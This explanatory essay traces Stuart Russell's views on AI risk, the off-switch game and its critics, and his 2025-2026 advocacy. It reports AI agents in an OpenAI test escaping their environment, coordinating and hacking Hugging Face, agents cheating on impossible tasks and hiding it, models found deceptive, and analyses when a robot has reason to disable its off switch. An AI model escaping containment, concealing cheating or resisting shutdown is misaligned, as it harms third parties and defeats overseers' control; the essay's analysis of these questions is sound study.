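On unintended behaviour, the safety lab Apollo Research found in December 2024 that advanced models such as OpenAI's o1 sometimes used deception to accomplish their goals, at rates between 0.3% and 10%. However, these results came from tests, not real-world use, and some of the scenarios were contrived.

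In 2026, however, a test did turn into an incident. Between May and July, OpenAI was testing AI agents in an isolated software environment. Some of them found unexpected ways to communicate, coordinated with one another and gained access to the internet. They then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack in July. OpenAI, which had realised what had happened only afterwards, revealed later that month that its own agents were responsible.

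Sceptics can fairly point out that people made the attack on Hugging Face possible. OpenAI built an environment the agents could escape and set some tasks that were impossible without cheating, which led some agents to cheat and try to hide it. But nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, and the company could not have called off an attack it didn't know about.

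## Russell's turn to AI risk

In the opening chapter of *Human Compatible*, Russell describes how he changed his mind. Soon after he moved to Berkeley, he read David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which a character asks a panel of leading literary theorists what would follow if everyone agreed with them. The question confuses them because they have thought mainly about winning the argument. Russell realized he could ask the leading figures in AI a similar question: "What if you succeed?" A version of it became the title of the textbook's last section in 1995.

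Russell writes that by the time of the third edition, many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might not be a good thing, but that most of them were outsiders to the field. The textbook's pages on human extinction fit this account, since they lean on Yudkowsky, who worked outside the universities. Russell became convinced only later, by 2013, that the issue belonged in the mainstream and was "possibly the most important question facing humanity".

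The sentence about wrong hands was therefore in print more than three years before Russell came to the conviction people now associate with him. He does not mention the sentence in the opening chapter or in *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), a later essay on the same question, although the essay's first note cites the textbook. An author can list extinction among six risks without thinking it the most important question in the world, so the dates don't conflict. But quoting the sentence as a summary of Russell's later views gets the order wrong.

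### From Dulwich to the *Huffington Post*

In 2013 the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main meetings, held a panel on AI's impacts. Russell does not mention it in the chapter. He writes that he first presented his ideas in public that November, at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London.

Most of the audience were retired people without a scientific background. Russell offered them five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future: everyone dies, everyone lives forever, people learn to travel faster than light, a superior alien civilisation visits, or people invent superintelligent AI. He chose the last because it could help prevent catastrophes and achieve eternal life and faster-than-light travel, if those are possible at all. He then asked the audience to imagine a message from aliens planning to arrive in thirty to fifty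 years. He thought there would be pandemonium, yet hardly anyone had reacted to the prospect of superintelligence.

Russell said that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history and "perhaps the last", meaning that human history might end. The line resembles Good's remark about the last invention people need ever make, but Good meant that machines would do the inventing from then on.

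The line reached a much larger audience the following spring. Russell was at a conference in Iceland when National Public Radio asked to interview him about *Transcendence*, a new film about superintelligent AI. He had not seen it, so on his way home he went to a cinema in Boston, where he watched anti-AI activists shoot a Berkeley AI professor, played by Johnny Depp. On 19 April 2014 the *Huffington Post* published a review of the film by Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, which included the line from Dulwich. Russell writes that from then on he was publicly committed to the view that his own field was a potential risk to his own species. The textbook he co-wrote had already mentioned "the end of the human race" in a heading in chapter 26, but only as something that "might" happen, which was a weaker commitment.

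### The standard model

Russell also changed his view of what makes AI dangerous. He and Norvig had ranked unintended learning as the gravest risk, but *Human Compatible* focuses on the machine's objective. Russell's "standard model" is the usual way of building AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and it works out how to achieve it. By 2022 he was writing that the standard model, despite all its achievements, "is a mistake".

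This is partly a criticism of his own book. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, cites the third edition for the classical view of rational agents and proposes a more general view in its place.

Russell finds the main objection to the standard model in a warning Wiener wrote in 1960, after seeing Arthur Samuel's draughts program learn to play far better than Samuel did. Wiener said that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with, they had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want. The warning is less reassuring than his 1950 remark, which sceptics like to quote.

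In Russell's view, the fixed objectives that cause a disaster will be ones that people gave the machine. His argument doesn't require a machine to become conscious and invent its own goals, only to be highly competent and have a badly specified objective. The textbook already included an example, a machine that ends suffering by ending humanity, but Russell now thinks such errors are almost inevitable once capable machines leave the laboratory.

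Russell's favourite present-day example shows how the two diagnoses overlap. Social media companies use algorithms designed to maximise clicks. The obvious method is to learn what each person likes, but an algorithm can also get more clicks by making people more predictable, and Russell argues that people with extreme political views are easier to predict. If a moderate user clicks on 5 items in every 100 and an extreme one clicks on 15, turning the first into the second triples the clicks. Russell also blames these algorithms for the resurgence of fascism, which is a lot to attribute to them, but the example doesn't depend on that claim.

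This is unintended learning in the third edition's terms, because nobody told the algorithm to change anyone's politics. Russell's later description would be that the algorithm had a bad objective, since it learned exactly what would raise its score. The later description is more useful to an engineer, who can change how the algorithm is scored.

It is less clear that the standard model fits today's chatbots. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. Developers train these models towards a score, so Russell can reply that the standard model still applies during training. But nobody wrote down what the finished model pursues, and it may differ from the score. For such systems, the third edition's ranking of learning as the worst danger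 may have been the better guess.

### The off-switch game

Russell's remedy is to have machines pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. He complains that since the 1980s AI researchers have accepted that a machine may be unsure of the state of the world, but have continued to assume that it knows its objective perfectly. His proposal would, in effect, have the machine estimate what people want, as it already estimates the state of the world.

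The general framework is the assistance game. In the simplest version, one person and one robot share the goal of a high score on the person's reward function, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each thing she might want and updates these probabilities as it observes what she does, asks for and leaves alone.

"The Off-Switch Game," a 2017 IJCAI paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives a very small example. A robot is considering an action but does not know how good it would be for the person it works for. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off.

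Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The robot compares three averages:

- Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is the robot's best option because the person knows whether the action is good or bad. She allows it or stops it accordingly, so the robot gets the benefit without the risk. The robot has no reason to disable the switch, since it would only lose the information she provides.

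In general, the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

U is the action's unknown worth to the person, π(U) is the probability that she lets an action of that worth go ahead, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the best the robot can do without her. Here Δ = 6 − 0 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if she always judges correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

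A robot with no doubts, by contrast, has a reason to disable the switch. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, and there is a 10 per cent chance that she will switch it off by mistake, waiting is worth 9 and acting is worth 10. Omohundro's chess program has the same problem, and on this analysis the cause is the robot's certainty about its objective.

### What the result assumes

In the game, the robot aims at the person's good, waiting has no drawback, and the robot can learn what she wants only from her. The most important assumption is that she judges correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relax this assumption with a "noisily rational" person, who makes mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake. The table applies their formula to the example above, with fairly high noise, and adds a person who decides by tossing a coin.

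| Person | Chance she allows the action if it is good | Chance she allows it if it is bad | Value of waiting | Robot's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 6 | Wait |
| Noisily rational | 73% | 12% | 3.4 | Wait |
| Coin-tosser | 50% | 50% | −1 | Switch itself off |

The paper's example of a bad judge is a toddler travelling alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car can determine what it should do and the toddler can't, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

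Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want doesn't know which plan to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. They also admit that if the robot could learn about the person's wishes in some other way, it might disable its off switch, find out what it needed and then decide for itself.

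Neth challenges the assumption about judgement most strongly. He starts from Russell's example of a robot, Rob, that is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, and asking is worth 18.

Neth then makes Rob more confident, with a range from −10 to +90. Booking is now worth 40 and asking 40.5. Asking gains so little that Rob does better to book without asking if the chance of a wrong answer is above about 1.2 per cent. Alice might give a wrong answer because she mumbles, lies, or deceives herself about what she likes. In the earlier example, with +10 and −20, the chance would have to exceed 43 per cent, and even then the robot would switch itself off, which does no harm.

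A referee replied to Neth that a robot with good reason to doubt an answer should not always obey it, as in the case of the toddler's car. Neth agrees, provided the robot's starting beliefs are reasonable. If they are strange, the robot may overrule people who are right. Russell wanted robots to be uncertain about their objective because designers can't write down a correct one, and Neth sees no reason to think that designers would find it easier to write down correct starting beliefs. To show the stakes, he borrows another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A robot that is confident enough, and distrusts people's answers a little, would go ahead without asking.

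His other objection is that a robot may not value information at all. The proof relies on a 1967 theorem by Good, who also predicted the intelligence explosion. Good showed that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off on average. But an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may rationally prefer not to know. So may an agent that suspects it will update its beliefs badly. Any real machine has reason to suspect this, because exact updating is computationally intractable.

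Other researchers have found a gap even when the person is perfectly rational. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the AI each see only part of the situation, and the AI can then have an incentive to disable the switch. For example, a satnav with data showing that the bridge ahead is out might have good reason to overrule a driver who doesn't know this, even if she is perfectly rational.

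*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes a proof that, with an imperfectly rational person, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty is therefore necessary, even though Neth's argument shows that it is not sufficient. Russell accepts much of the difficulty about human error. He writes that if a machine watched somebody lose at chess and assumed that the player was rational, it would conclude that the player wanted to lose. His view that machines will therefore need a realistic model of how people make mistakes is sensible research advice, but far from a guarantee.

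### The fourth edition and Norvig

Russell and Norvig built the new view into the textbook's fourth edition in 2020. They explain in the preface that they no longer assume the system knows its objective. It may be uncertain what people want, and must behave acceptably while it learns what to maximise. The chapter on simple decisions now covers unknown preferences and a version of the off-switch problem, and a later chapter introduces assistance games.

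The older algorithms can stay in the book because, as Russell puts it, the standard model is an extreme special case of the new one. It applies where people can state the objective completely, as they can in chess. But the textbook adopted the new definition before most of the methods existed. Two years after the fourth edition came out, Russell still listed search, game playing, planning and reinforcement learning among the areas that researchers needed to rebuild without a fixed, known objective.

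Norvig also signed the new preface, so the change of definition is as much his as Russell's. He has been much less prominent in the public argument about extinction. In 2015 both men signed an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. In a 2021 interview with Stanford University, which he had just joined, Norvig said that AI's most pressing questions were now about people. That is a milder position than the one in *Human Compatible*, and co-writing a textbook with Russell does not show that he shares the rest of Russell's views.

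### Russell in 2025 and 2026

Russell now spends much of his time trying to persuade governments. He founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (Stellar Moments, 2026) lists him as president pro tempore of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. In July 2025, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he told a reporter that he hoped to reduce the "arms race mentality" (Jin, 2025, *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First*).

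He made a sharper version of the argument in New Delhi the following February. Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* that Russell believes the head of every main AI company wants to disarm, but that none can do so alone because competitors would overtake the company and its investors would remove its head. He therefore blames governments, and called it "a total dereliction of duty" to let private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on earth. If he is right about the company heads, better engineering will not be enough, since those who knew how to build a safer machine might still feel unable to wait for it.

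In a January 2026 interview with Handelsblatt, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, Russell said that companies should have to prove that human-level or superintelligent AI is safe and benefits people before they build it. He admitted that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aeroplane.

In the autumn OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. The headline makes him sound more despairing than he is. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same interview, he first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it because people took it to mean that the only solution was a machine that knows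 exactly what they want. He thinks that goal is unattainable. The same thought led him to the off-switch game, in which the robot is safer because it is uncertain what people want.

Russell has meanwhile returned to warning about misuse. In 2022 he was already worried that even a complete solution to the control problem would not stop "the next Dr. Evil" from removing the safety catch and deploying a badly designed system that destroys the world. In that case, both the person and the machine would be the "wrong hands". By November 2026 he had a more immediate worry about open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. In an interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR, summarised in Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he said that within a year such models could be powerful enough for users to create biological weapons after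 removing the safeguards. Since nobody can recall a model after its release, he suggested that manufacturers build a security lock into the chips.

He also called for a universal way to shut down AI agents, using a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself. He expects this to be difficult to build. The code would be for machines that have a reason to resist shutdown, unlike the robot in the off-switch game, which could disable its switch but has no incentive to. In Russell's view, such machines could include almost any capable system that companies build on the standard model.
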